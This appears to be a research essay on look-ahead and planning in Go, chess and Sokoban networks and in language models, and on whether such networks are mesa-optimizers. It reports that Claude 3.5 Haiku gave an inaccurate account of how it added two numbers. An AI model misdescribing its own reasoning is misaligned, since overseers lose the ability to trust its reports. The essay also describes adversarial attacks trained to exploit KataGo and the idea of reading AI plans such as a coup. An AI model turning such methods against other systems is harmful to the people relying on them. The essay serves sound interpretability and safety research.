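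Leela Zero is an open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, separate from the chess network called Leela here. Its input contains only the positions of the stones over the last eight turns and whose move it is. Its largest network is convolutional, with 47 million parameters in 40 layers. Each layer has 256 channels, which are grids with one number for every point on the board.

Haoxing Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, built 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether a ladder breaker was present. Without a breaker, the policy network gave the move that continues the ladder a log probability of −0.925 on average, which corresponds to 39.7%. With one, the average was −3.375, or 3.4%. Du then patched in activations from the board with the breaker and measured

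effect = (patched − without breaker) / (with breaker − without breaker)

where each term is a log probability. An effect of 0% means the patch did nothing, and 100% means it accounts for the whole difference.

Patching only channel 118 in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%, enough to lower a probability of 39.7% to about 5.6%, although it changes only 1,805 numbers. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%. Information can travel at most two points per layer in this network, and channel 118 registers the breaker about as early as that limit allows.

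At this speed, the network probably doesn't play the ladder out move by move. In Du's example, information about the breaker needs at least four layers to reach the ladder move, so the breaker is about seven or eight lines away. Playing the ladder out that far takes about 30 moves, but the first five layers contain only about ten sequential convolutions. The network could still work out segments of the ladder in parallel and join them, as the tree-climbing network of Brinkmann and colleagues does with long paths, but checking along the diagonal would be simpler.

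Another of Du's tests points towards the simpler account. When Du removed the ladder by moving a black stone, the policy changed completely, but channel 118 hardly changed. The channel seems to indicate that the defender has a stone in a certain direction, whether or not a ladder is heading there. Later layers must combine this with information about the ladder.

The network also judged ladders much less accurately when more or fewer moves than usual had already been played, so Du used only two starting lengths. Du suggests that long ladders are rare in the training games because strong players almost never play them out. A general procedure for following the moves shouldn't have this problem, since a ladder that is further along has fewer moves left to work out.

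These results don't rule out look-ahead. Du didn't probe for the ladder's future moves, and all the boards had simple breakers, for which the diagonal check and a full calculation give the same answer. Du analysed ladders running in only one direction, but work by two other researchers suggests that the network has a similar early feature for each of the other directions. The formation of channel 118 remains largely unexplained, because the 154 earlier components that Du identified as important for it account for only 31.5% of the ladder effect.

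### Groups that form a ring

The best-known failures of Go networks involve judging whether a group is safe. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo misjudges groups that form a ring.

Researchers trained an adversary by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. It trained only on data from its own turns, and its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, so the researchers restricted when KataGo could pass and trained a second one. The second learned to get KataGo to build a ring of stones around a smaller group, then surround the ring from outside and capture it.

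Training this adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it loses to human amateurs. But it won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without tree search, at about the level of a top-100 European player. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits (simulations of the tree search) per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits.

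KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before it loses the ring. The strategy is simple enough for a person to play without a computer's help. A Go expert among the researchers used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

To find out where the judgement goes wrong, Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on a position with a ring and on one that differs by a single stone and has no ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, then differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26. Later training on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. This suggests where to look for the cause of the mistake but doesn't explain it.

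KataGo's developer, David Wu, proposed an explanation for the failures in comments on Du's post. A convolutional network can count a group's eyes only by passing partial counts from point to point along the stones. This gives the right total in an ordinary group, but in a ring the count can travel all the way round and add the same eye again, so a group with one eye or less looks as if it had several. Groups with two or more eyes almost always survive in training, whatever surrounds them, so the network learns to treat a group with a high count as safe. Wu's hypothesis fits the failures well, but nobody seems to have confirmed it by examining a network's internals.

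### Defences and their failures

From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play training games started from ring positions. The new networks soon beat the original adversary, but *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) showed that they kept losing to new ones.

They also tested two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against KataGo. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer (a transformer designed for images) and trained it from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits per move. It won two of three games against professionals.

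The table lists results from both papers. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the later study by the research nonprofit that published it, FAR.AI.

| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Games the attack won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | New ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
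| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | New ring attack | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more positions added | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
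| KataGo after nine rounds against adversaries | New ring attack | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | New ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo apparently treats recapture as possible, but a rule against repeating the board forbids it. The network's input marks the moves that this rule forbids, so it had the information needed to avoid the mistake.

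The transformer's failure weakens the explanation based on convolutions. With attention, a transformer doesn't need to pass counts around a ring, though it could still have learned to do so. The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never have to learn about positions it doesn't create.

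Self-play doesn't fully explain the failures either. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks without self-play, on a million games between strong human players. One was convolutional, and the other mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Both played the original adversary from openings that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70.4% of the games, and the mixed network lost 23.9%. Some of the losses may reflect weaker play, since both networks are small.

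Attention seems to have helped here, but Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network. Tseng and colleagues found that it is relatively easy to defend against a fixed attack but much harder to resist a new one.

No defence published since then appears to have held against a newly trained adversary. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still cited ladders and these attacks as examples of flaws in programs trained like AlphaZero.

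### Did the networks learn a general procedure?

These failures aren't good evidence that Go networks lack look-ahead. KataGo uses a tree search program and still loses with 10 million visits per move. The search relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and the network's evaluation is wrong until the capture is near. A network that had learned to look ahead internally would have the same problem if it misevaluated the positions at the end of its lines.

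Go networks provide more evidence about how general a network's evaluation is. If Wu is right, the network learned a procedure for counting eyes that works for groups of almost any shape but fails when the group forms a loop. That is much more general than memorized positions, but it isn't a correct algorithm. In the same comments, Wu points out that Leela Zero sometimes fails to notice that a large group has only one liberty left. He concludes that such networks learn "heuristics on top of heuristics" that almost always work.

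The defended networks support this view. After nine rounds of training, KataGo beat every earlier adversary in most games, but it often lost to a new one that formed a slightly different ring. Humans find the variants about equally easy to handle. If the training had corrected the underlying procedure, such small changes shouldn't matter so much. The training seems to have taught the network to handle only particular kinds of ring.

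The win rates don't measure how common the flaw is, though. An adversary steers every game towards the same weakness, so even a procedure that is right in nearly all positions could lose most games. These ring groups are rare in ordinary play, and a network can be superhuman without judging them correctly. The tests of chess networks on unusual boards have the same limitation to a lesser degree, because nobody chose those boards by searching for the network's worst mistakes.

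### Future moves in Go transformers

No published study seems to have looked for future moves inside a Go transformer. The closest is another experiment by Ju and colleagues, who trained a probe to predict whether the defender in a ladder would escape. They used about 1.7 million ladders from human games, half of which ended in escape. The probe was right 59.2% of the time on the convolutional network and 80.0% on the mixed one.

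The first figure may not be close to chance, because the probe could also give an uncertain answer, which counted as wrong. The gap still suggests that transformer layers make the result of a long forced line easier to read. But the probe predicts only who wins the ladder, which a diagonal check could often determine. It doesn't test whether the network represents any of the moves or uses the result to choose its own move. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) had earlier probed two Go policy networks for terms that human commentators use. Like AlphaZero's chess concepts, these terms mostly describe the present position.

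The evidence that large game-playing networks represent their own future moves therefore still comes largely from one family of chess networks, studied by Jenner and colleagues. A Go transformer would be a more independent test, especially one without chess-specific attention biases. KataGo began to support transformers in 2026. Ladders would make the experiment fairly simple to set up because a researcher can list dozens of future moves in advance. Boards with an extra attacking stone in front of the breaker, like the stone on F5, would then show whether the network follows those moves or only checks the diagonal.

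## Does looking ahead make a chess network a mesa-optimizer?

Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network a mesa-optimizer if it searches a space of options for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Look-ahead alone doesn't meet this definition, because a network can look ahead without comparing lines of play or having any general measure of a good result. The term describes the kind of algorithm the network runs and doesn't imply a separate agent hidden inside it.

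Hubinger and colleagues admit that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, so it is hard to decide whether a given network is one. The complete Leela engine is a clear case to start from because it uses tree search.

### The engine optimizes by design

The engine's options are the legal moves and the lines that follow from them. Its objective is an explicit number, the value network's estimate of the result. In AlphaZero's form of MCTS, the program moves down the tree by choosing, at each position, the move m with the highest

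Q(m) + c · P(m) · √N / (1 + N(m))

Here Q(m) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through m, and P(m) is the policy network's probability for m. N(m) is the number of visits to m, N is the total number of visits to all moves from the same position, and c is the weight given to exploration. As *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* explains, after searching, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

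The tree search is optimization but not mesa-optimization, because programmers wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues cite chess and Go as tasks for which engineers had to build an optimizer by hand. They add that a hand-written search may make a second, learned one less useful. That probably applies only partly to Leela's policy network, because looking ahead should help it predict the outcome of the tree search.

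### The network, part by part

Without the tree search, the network still has a space of options, since it scores every legal move. An image classifier also meets this part of the definition because it scores many possible labels, yet Hubinger and colleagues say that such networks are not, in general, optimizers.

There is some evidence of search. In positions with two good lines, Cruz found that the score of each first move depends on that line's third move, but the effects were small and came from few positions. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, partly because of anecdotal evidence that he and his colleagues couldn't turn into systematic experiments.

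The evidence is weakest for the objective. The value network is the obvious candidate because it outputs the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, but the policy network doesn't take these probabilities as input. Both outputs branch off from the same shared layers, so one branch can estimate the chance of winning without guiding the other. The estimate is also for the current position, whereas a search needs to score the position at the end of each line it considers.

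For the knight sacrifice on g6, this would mean that the network has an internal measure of how good the position is after the rook mates on h4, and applies the same measure to the alternatives. The published experiments on Leela's look-ahead don't identify such a measure. The closest result is Jenner and colleagues' finding that the choice of move often depends on what a piece could do from the square it reaches on the third move. So the consequences of a line affect which move the network chooses, but it may not rate them on a common scale.

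If the move scores counted as the objective because the network picks the move with the highest score, every policy network would be an optimizer, including one that used only heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about bottle caps. Any object's behaviour maximizes an objective that gives 1 for whatever the object does and 0 for everything else, so we learn nothing about the object from knowing this.

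### Changing the goal and keeping the search

The post about the chess paper includes Jenner's personal reflections, which he says his colleagues might not endorse. He didn't expect to find a compact, explicit representation of the objective. He thinks that any search in Leela would be specific to chess and probably involve many chess heuristics, and that it could work without representing the goal of winning anywhere. For example, one part of the network might favour lines that open a file towards the enemy king, and another might favour lines that win a queen, both of which would help Leela win.

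Jenner also thinks it quite unlikely that Leela contains retargetable search, meaning a search whose goal one could replace while keeping the rest. A simple chess program without any learned parts shows what this would involve. It assigns +1 to positions where the opponent is checkmated, −1 to positions where its own side is, and 0 to draws. It then works backwards with

V(position) = max over its own moves of [min over the opponent's replies of V(next position)]

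A programmer can make the program try to get checkmated, the aim of what chess composers call a selfmate, by swapping the +1 and the −1. The program still generates moves, considers the opponent's strongest resistance and compares lines in the same way, but it now assumes that the opponent is trying not to give mate. In the position with the knight sacrifice, the altered program would reject the knight move because it leads to the opponent's king being mated.

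The full Leela engine would be harder to retarget. Reversing the sign of its value estimates would make Q favour losing lines, but P would still come from a policy network trained to find good moves. If that network gave 90% to a strong move and 0.1% to a blunder that allows mate, the exploration term for the blunder would start out 900 times smaller. The search might still find the blunder eventually, but the policy network, which normally makes the search efficient, would slow it down.

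It isn't clear what one would change inside the network to give it a different goal. Jenner and his colleagues didn't look for retargetable search, so his view is a guess, though it seems reasonable. Training never required Leela to pursue a different goal, so Leela gained nothing from keeping the goal separate from the heuristics. Existing tests on other goals don't show whether its search is retargetable. In Horde chess, where the objective changes, the network received no information about its new goal, and steering Leela with chess concepts only changes which kinds of moves it prefers.

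Retargetable search matters for AI safety because it would let researchers find a system's goal and perhaps replace it. It would also make a wrong goal more dangerous, since the system could pursue it competently in new situations. Jenner thinks the usual safety reasons for studying learned search apply to systems with retargetable search, and he rates his results as only mildly useful for safety. The paper gave a slightly more hopeful view, suggesting that Leela or similar networks might serve as test beds for the risks of mesa-optimization.

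### Reading plans without finding a goal

One commenter on the post replied that researchers may not need to find the objective. If the methods worked on future systems that plan in the real world, researchers could read out the future actions that justify a system's present ones. They could then tell whether it was planning a coup, even if it had no explicit representation of its goal. Jenner agreed that explicit objectives might matter less for safety than his post implied.

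The reply seems right for chess. If a probe finds the rook's move to h4, Black knows what to prevent, whatever Leela's objective is. But Jenner gave several reasons why the approach might not work outside chess.

Jenner took two of his reasons from the paper's caveats. Chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly, and the puzzles were a narrow selection. He added that much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in ordinary positions, which add up over a game. Chess also has clearly defined states and actions, so researchers know what a future move is and roughly where to look for it. He expects networks that model the real world to be much messier.

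The lack of known answers may be the hardest of these problems. The researchers could train their probes on Leela because each puzzle came with a known correct line. With a system that acts in the world, they might have no example where they knew for certain why it acted. A probe for plans to seize power would need examples of such plans, and the network might represent artificial examples differently from real ones.

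Jenner's last reason was that he and his colleagues don't understand Leela well enough. He said their results so far don't show whether Leela is optimizing for winning or for some other objective that correlates closely with winning.

### Winning or something close to it

Hubinger and colleagues explain why this question is hard to answer. If a network does contain an objective, training affects it only through the network's behaviour:

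θ* = argmax over θ of E[B(p_θ)], where p_θ = argmax over p of E[M(p | θ)]

θ stands for the network's parameters and p for a policy, or way of choosing actions. B is the objective used in training, M is the objective inside the network, and E is the average over training cases. The first formula selects parameters by how well the resulting policy scores on B, and M doesn't appear in it directly. Two internal objectives that lead to the same policy therefore score equally well in training.

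Their example is an agent that is rewarded when a lamp is on and can light it only by pressing a button. An agent that maximizes light and one that maximizes button presses behave identically in that environment. In chess, one network might look for lines that end in a win, and another for lines that gain material or expose the enemy king. Both could choose the knight sacrifice, and both could represent the rook's move to h4. Patching and probing the representation of that move would give the same results for both.

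There are also reasons to expect a substitute objective. Working out how present actions lead to a distant goal takes computation, and training can instead give the network an easier goal that usually leads to the same outcome. A network with one forward pass per move has little computation to spare. Even Leela's training objective isn't quite winning, since the policy network learns to imitate a tree search and only the value network learns from game results.

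Some of Leela's mistakes look as if it were pursuing a substitute objective. On composed problems, its value estimate depended heavily on material, even where it had chosen the winning move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles have a winning line that ends in checkmate. Across the forgotten puzzles, Leela usually plays a quiet move instead. A network whose objective was a safe advantage might make such mistakes, but so might one with no objective, if its heuristics for safety were too strong in these positions. Jenner is reasonably optimistic that researchers could answer the question for Leela, though only with a lot of additional work.

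Concern about existential risk partly motivated the project, but he told Filan that its impact on that risk is "probably not that amazing". He would like general methods for telling whether a network plans internally, and where in the network it does so. He said the researchers defined look-ahead mainly by what they could demonstrate, not by thinking carefully about which kinds of planning would be dangerous.

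### A learned objective in Sokoban

Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have found an objective represented inside their Sokoban agent, and conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. Unlike Leela, this agent had no search results to imitate. It learned only from rewards: 10 points for solving a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and −0.1 for every step. It also has a memory that lasts from one step to the next. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that such memory favours mesa-optimization because it gives a network more time to finish its computations.

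Taufeeque and colleagues list four things a search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a model of where each action leads, a heuristic for what to explore, and a value function for choosing among plans. They find at least a partial counterpart of each in the network. The value function's counterpart is the strength of the activations in the path channels.

They tested what this value measures on a level where a box could reach the target by a route of length 13 or one of length 7. They wrote both routes into the network's activations, leaving out the last two squares of each. The network completed both routes and chose the longer one, even though its six extra squares would lower the score by at least 0.6 points, at 0.1 points per step. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one still had two, the network chose the shorter one.

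The network therefore seems to select the route that first connects to the target with a strong activation, not the one with the fewest steps. Leela has not had this kind of test, which separates the training reward from something that normally accompanies it and shows which of the two the network follows.

The path channels less clearly represent an objective in the sense Hubinger and colleagues intended. The channels' activations are explicit and determine which plan wins, but they don't encode the preference for short routes. The competition between routes also has built-in biases, such as a stronger weight for moving down than for moving right, which can break ties between equally good routes. In the slides for their later talk, Taufeeque and colleagues call what they found "sort of a value function", though they still describe the network as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer.

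Calling the network a mesa-optimizer seems defensible if a learned measure for ranking plans is enough, but not if the goal has to be stated separately from the planning machinery. The researchers found similar path channels and competition between routes in four other networks of the same design, so the structure isn't unique to one training run. They still can't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why slightly changing an obstacle sometimes leads it to a different plan.

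A comparable experiment in chess could use positions with two forced lines of equal length, one that gives mate and one that only wins a queen. Researchers would first have to find where Leela stores information about how each line ends. If swapping that information between the lines reversed Leela's preference between the two first moves, Leela would probably have a common measure of outcomes. Researchers could then vary the endings to test whether that measure tracks winning or something close to it, for instance by comparing a small advantage that is certain to win with a large gain of material that only draws.

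## How much carries over to pretrained language models?

Leela learned from the results of a search program, while a language model learns from text by people who often thought ahead as they wrote. A poet may choose a rhyme before writing the rest of the line, and a mathematician usually knows where a proof is going. A model could predict such text better by working out what the writer was heading for. How much this helps depends on how often writers choose a word to fit the words that come later.

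### What the training rewards

Hanna and Ameisen test language models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant". A model that hasn't worked out the noun will favour "a", which is far more common than "an". Suppose it gives "an" a probability of 20%, while a model that anticipates "accountant" gives it 95%. The training loss for a word is minus the logarithm of its probability, so anticipating the noun saves

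−ln 0.20 − (−ln 0.95) ≈ 1.61 − 0.05 = 1.56

on one word. Training then supplies the correct "an" in either case, and both models can predict "accountant" from there. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this practice, known as teacher forcing, reduces the pressure to plan, because a model never has to continue from its own mistakes. They think models may learn to plan only after using up simpler ways of reducing the loss.

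Teacher forcing doesn't separate language models from Leela, though, because Leela also learned from one position at a time and never had to play on after its own bad move. The bigger difference is how often the right answer depends on what comes later. A chess move is good because of what it leads to, and the search results that Leela imitated take this into account in every position, whereas most words can be predicted well enough from the words before them without looking ahead.

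In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues trained small networks of the same design on different tasks. They summarized each network's activations over the input as one of a limited number of codes, A, and did the same for the activations behind each later token, B. They then measured how much the two codes reveal about each other:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

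This quantity, called mutual information, is zero if A and B are independent. It fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens when the task was to continue sentences in an artificial grammar, but stayed high along the path when the task was to find a path through a graph. On short paths, it was higher for the second intermediate node than for the first, perhaps because the network worked back from the goal. Training the networks to predict several tokens at once made no consistent difference.

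Ordinary next-token training can therefore produce activations that carry information about later steps, if the task demands it. But the presence of that information doesn't show that a network uses it. Each of these networks also learned only one task, so they resemble the puzzle networks more than a model trained on general text.

Chess networks trained on human games are the closest to language models in how they are trained, but they offer less evidence of look-ahead than Leela does. Litman found little sign that Maia-3 looks further ahead when its rating input is raised, but didn't look directly for future moves in those experiments.

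After pretraining, most chatbots are trained further by producing whole answers and receiving feedback, so a model that writes "a" has to continue from it. Hanna and Ameisen expect such training to create more pressure to plan. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found stronger signs of planning in models after instruction tuning than in the same models before it. But the tuned models also rhymed better, so the gain may not be specific to planning.

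### One pass or many

Leela has to fit any calculation into the 15 layers of a single pass. A language model can write out intermediate steps, so it has less need to look ahead within a pass. It may solve hard problems this way without containing anything like Leela's look-ahead.

Large language models, on the other hand, have more layers, with 64 in Qwen3-32B and 80 in Llama-3.1-70B. One pass through them can chain some steps. For example, when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activates features that represent Texas, and these activate features for Austin. When researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. A shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin seems to operate alongside these two steps. But both steps recall facts, and neither uses a future word to choose an earlier one.

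A language model also can't simply continue a long calculation from one token to the next. Attention passes information between positions layer by layer, so a result computed only in a late layer can't reach the early layers at the next token unless the model outputs it as text. The Sokoban networks, which carry their activations over from step to step, don't have this limit.

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how early in a model's written reasoning its activations contain the final answer. They trained probes on Qwen3-32B and on a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained for the tasks. One of the 12 tasks was to say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. Without written reasoning, the models did little better than chance. With it, the probe's estimate stayed near 50% while the model counted, and passed 90% only after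 the last digit. On some easier tasks, the probes found rough signals of the answer from the start.

Xu and colleagues conclude that language models have a "myopic" planning horizon. The counting task is a poor test of this because it requires hardly any planning. A model can encode the plan to go through the list without encoding the final count. The result does show that the model didn't finish the calculation internally before writing it out. Leela can't write out intermediate steps, so the chess results are weak evidence about how a language model divides the work between its layers and its text.

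### Networks that read games as text

Some researchers have trained language-model transformers on records of games, which keeps the fixed rules and exact positions of a board game while making the training more like a language model's. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced the best-known example, Othello-GPT, which has eight layers and 25 million parameters. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8×8 board and capture the opponent's discs by enclosing them in a line. The network's training data contained only lists of moves, without the rules or a board.

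Even so, researchers could read from the network's activations which squares were empty, which belonged to the player to move and which to the opponent. When they edited this internal board, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the edited board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found similar board features in seven language models trained on Othello for the study, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5.

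Othello-GPT is good evidence that a network trained on sequences can work out the situation behind them. It isn't evidence of planning, because the network is tracking the present board. Planning also wouldn't have improved its predictions. Its training games consist of random legal moves, so the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability, whatever moves come later.

Othello-GPT also tracks the board less systematically than the probes suggest. Researchers who examined its neurons found many narrow rules. One neuron responds when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. It doesn't respond to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. It also fires in some positions where the rule gives the wrong result, and later layers have to correct the mistake. The researchers' best guess was that the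 network relies on a large collection of independent heuristics, although they couldn't rule out a more general algorithm alongside them. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) likewise cites Othello-GPT as a case where an internal model of the world explains only part of a system's behaviour.

There may be a structural reason for these heuristics. A programmer would store the board and update it after each move. Othello-GPT finishes computing the board only in the second half of its layers. Its early layers can't use that result at the next move, so it has to recompute the board from the list of moves every time. Leela receives the board as input, so it can use all its layers to choose a move. A language model, like Othello-GPT, must first infer what situation the text describes, which uses some of its extra depth.

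In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a network on real chess games to predict the next character of the game record. Linear probes could read the board state from the network's activations, and Karvonen could edit the network's representation of the board. The network had also learned to estimate the players' skill, which helps it predict moves because weak and strong players choose differently. Adding a vector for higher skill to its activations raised its win rate by up to 2.6 times.

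A network that imitates people also imitates their weaker moves, so its ordinary play can understate its ability. Similarly, a language model might be able to plan ahead but seldom do so, because the text it imitates seldom requires it. Karvonen's experiments don't test this, since they concern the current board and the players' skill, not future moves.

### What is a future move in a text?

When Jenner and colleagues looked for signs of the third move inside Leela, they knew the piece would land on one of 64 squares, all already in the network's input. The attention head L12H12 can carry information from h4 before the rook gets there because h4 already has a position in the input. A word that a language model hasn't written yet has no such position, so the model has to store any plan for that word at some earlier token, and researchers have to guess which one.

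*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) recommends chess for studying language models because researchers know the exact state of the game, whereas the situation that ordinary text describes is hard to establish. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) also treats language models separately from games. It uses well-defined domains such as geometry and games to develop an account of what neural networks understand, and argues that language models need further treatment because one has to ask first whether they understand language, and then whether this gives them an understanding of the world.

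Text also has no engine to supply the right continuation, so researchers choose unusual tasks that fix part of it in advance, such as rhyming couplets, where the second line has to end with a word that rhymes with the last word of the first. On ordinary text, Ma and Rui found that probes got steadily worse at predicting tokens further ahead, and at eight tokens they did about as well as guessing from how common each token is. The rhyming word in a couplet also comes about eight tokens after the first line on average, but probes at the end of that line predicted it far better. Couplets, like the filtered chess puzzles, are useful for finding planning but are a poor guide to how common it is.

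A model can represent the rhyme early without looking ahead. Hanna and Ameisen distinguish forward planning, in which a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word, from backward planning, in which the representation also shapes the words leading up to it. Only backward planning is look-ahead in the sense used here, because it requires the future word to affect the present one.

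### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known example of both comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic's researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like". When the researchers suppressed them, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it.

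The researchers then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. The next line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases, usually in a sentence where the word made some sense. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their method missed some of the features.

This evidence is stronger than the evidence from Leela in one respect. The researchers could insert a new target into Claude 3.5 Haiku and see the model write towards it, while Jenner and colleagues did not show that adding a representation of a different future move made Leela prefer another present move. But the Haiku study covers a fairly small number of examples, and Maar and colleagues point out that outsiders can't reproduce it because the model is proprietary.

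It is also weak evidence of search, because although two candidate words were active at once, the experiments don't show that the model compared how the two lines would turn out. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested for alternatives more systematically in their path-finding networks. Each graph had two correct paths and an incorrect one, with no shared nodes along the way. When a network trained on next tokens wrote one correct path, its earlier activations shared 7.6 times as much information with the other correct path as with the incorrect one. On longer paths, the ratio was only 1.45. The networks therefore kept some information about the path they didn't choose, but they may just have marked every node on a route to the goal, which requires no comparison between routes.

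### Mixed results in open models

Hanna and Ameisen examined five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On sentences like the one about the accountant, the two smallest always chose "a", while the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Switching off the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely. Amplifying them fivefold helped models that had chosen the wrong article. Much of this effect passed through other features that promote the article, so it doesn't just reflect a direct association between the two words. But models steered with the same features often wrote the planned noun and seldom the matching article.

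This is look-ahead by a single word. There is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead to the 3rd move in sacrifices, and weaker evidence that it looks ahead to the 5th and 7th.

Hanna and Ameisen's results on couplets were mostly negative. The largest model found a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. When the researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. But the words the models wrote before the new rhyme made it no easier to reach than the original words did. In most cases, the model seems to pick up the rhyme from the first line only as it nears the end of the second.

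Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found signs of planning in all of them. They took the average activations at the end of first lines with one rhyme, h̄₁, and with another, h̄₂, and added the vector

s = 1.5 · (h̄₂ − h̄₁)

to switch a model from the first rhyme to the second. To test whether the second line prepared for its rhyme, they deleted the first line and the final word, and had the model fill in that word again. Every model returned to the intended rhyme more often than chance. After steering, most returned to the new rhyme about as often. In a separate test with questions, steering towards a different answer also changed the article before it.

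The two studies probably reached different conclusions partly because they used different tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it filled in the last word, and that steering may have produced the new rhyme regardless of the words before it. Maar and colleagues left only the second line, so any preparation in that line would have been visible.

However, this preparation may cover only the last few words. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the rhyme information, which usually affect the output towards the end of the line. In one couplet, steering changed "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in golden light". The word "golden" already makes "light" likely, whatever the first line was. Hanna and Ameisen also found features in their larger models that seem to plan short phrases such as "in the night". These results suggest that the models can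 plan a phrase but seldom a whole line.

### A plan or a look back?

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all of Maar and colleagues' models, but on its own it is weak evidence of planning. That word is already in the text, like a piece already on the board, and a model needs its sound to rhyme. The same intervention would work on a model that improvised the second line and used the first line's rhyme only when choosing the final word.

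The line break is a better place to look, because it has no sound of its own. Ma and Rui patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme, at one token but in all layers at once, and counted how often the second line took the new rhyme:

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
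| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

When Ma and Rui patched Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time, the influence on the rhyme moved from the last word to the line break around layer 30. Patching the best single layer changed the rhyme in 63% of cases, and patching only the outputs of five attention heads changed it in 57%. As in Leela, a few heads seem to account for much of the effect. The percentages are rough because they come from five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each.

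Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large. Maar and colleagues likewise found a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Neither group can say what sets these models apart. Until someone can, a finding about planning in one language model may not apply to another of similar ability, and it is even less certain that a finding in Leela would apply.

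### One mechanism or many?

In Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, a general search process becomes more worthwhile as the domain becomes more diverse. The mechanisms found so far in language models are more piecemeal. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for articles and couplets, and concluded that a model learns to plan separately for each task, depending on how common the task is and how much it affects the training loss. In Gemma2 9B, the heads that carry a rhyme contribute little when the model answers questions. These results fit Freeborn's hypothesis that neural networks mostly acquire locally reliable fragments of understanding instead of a few general principles. Leela's reuse of head L12H12 for the 3rd and 5th moves is more general, but only within one family of tactics.

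Language models also use heuristics for tasks that have an exact method. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates on one path that the sum is near 92. On another, it recognizes that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Combining the two gives 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The feature for 6 and 9 also helps the model predict times in an astronomical table and years in journal citations. A component can be useful in many contexts without belonging to a general procedure, which is another reason not to treat the reuse of L12H12 as strong evidence of one.

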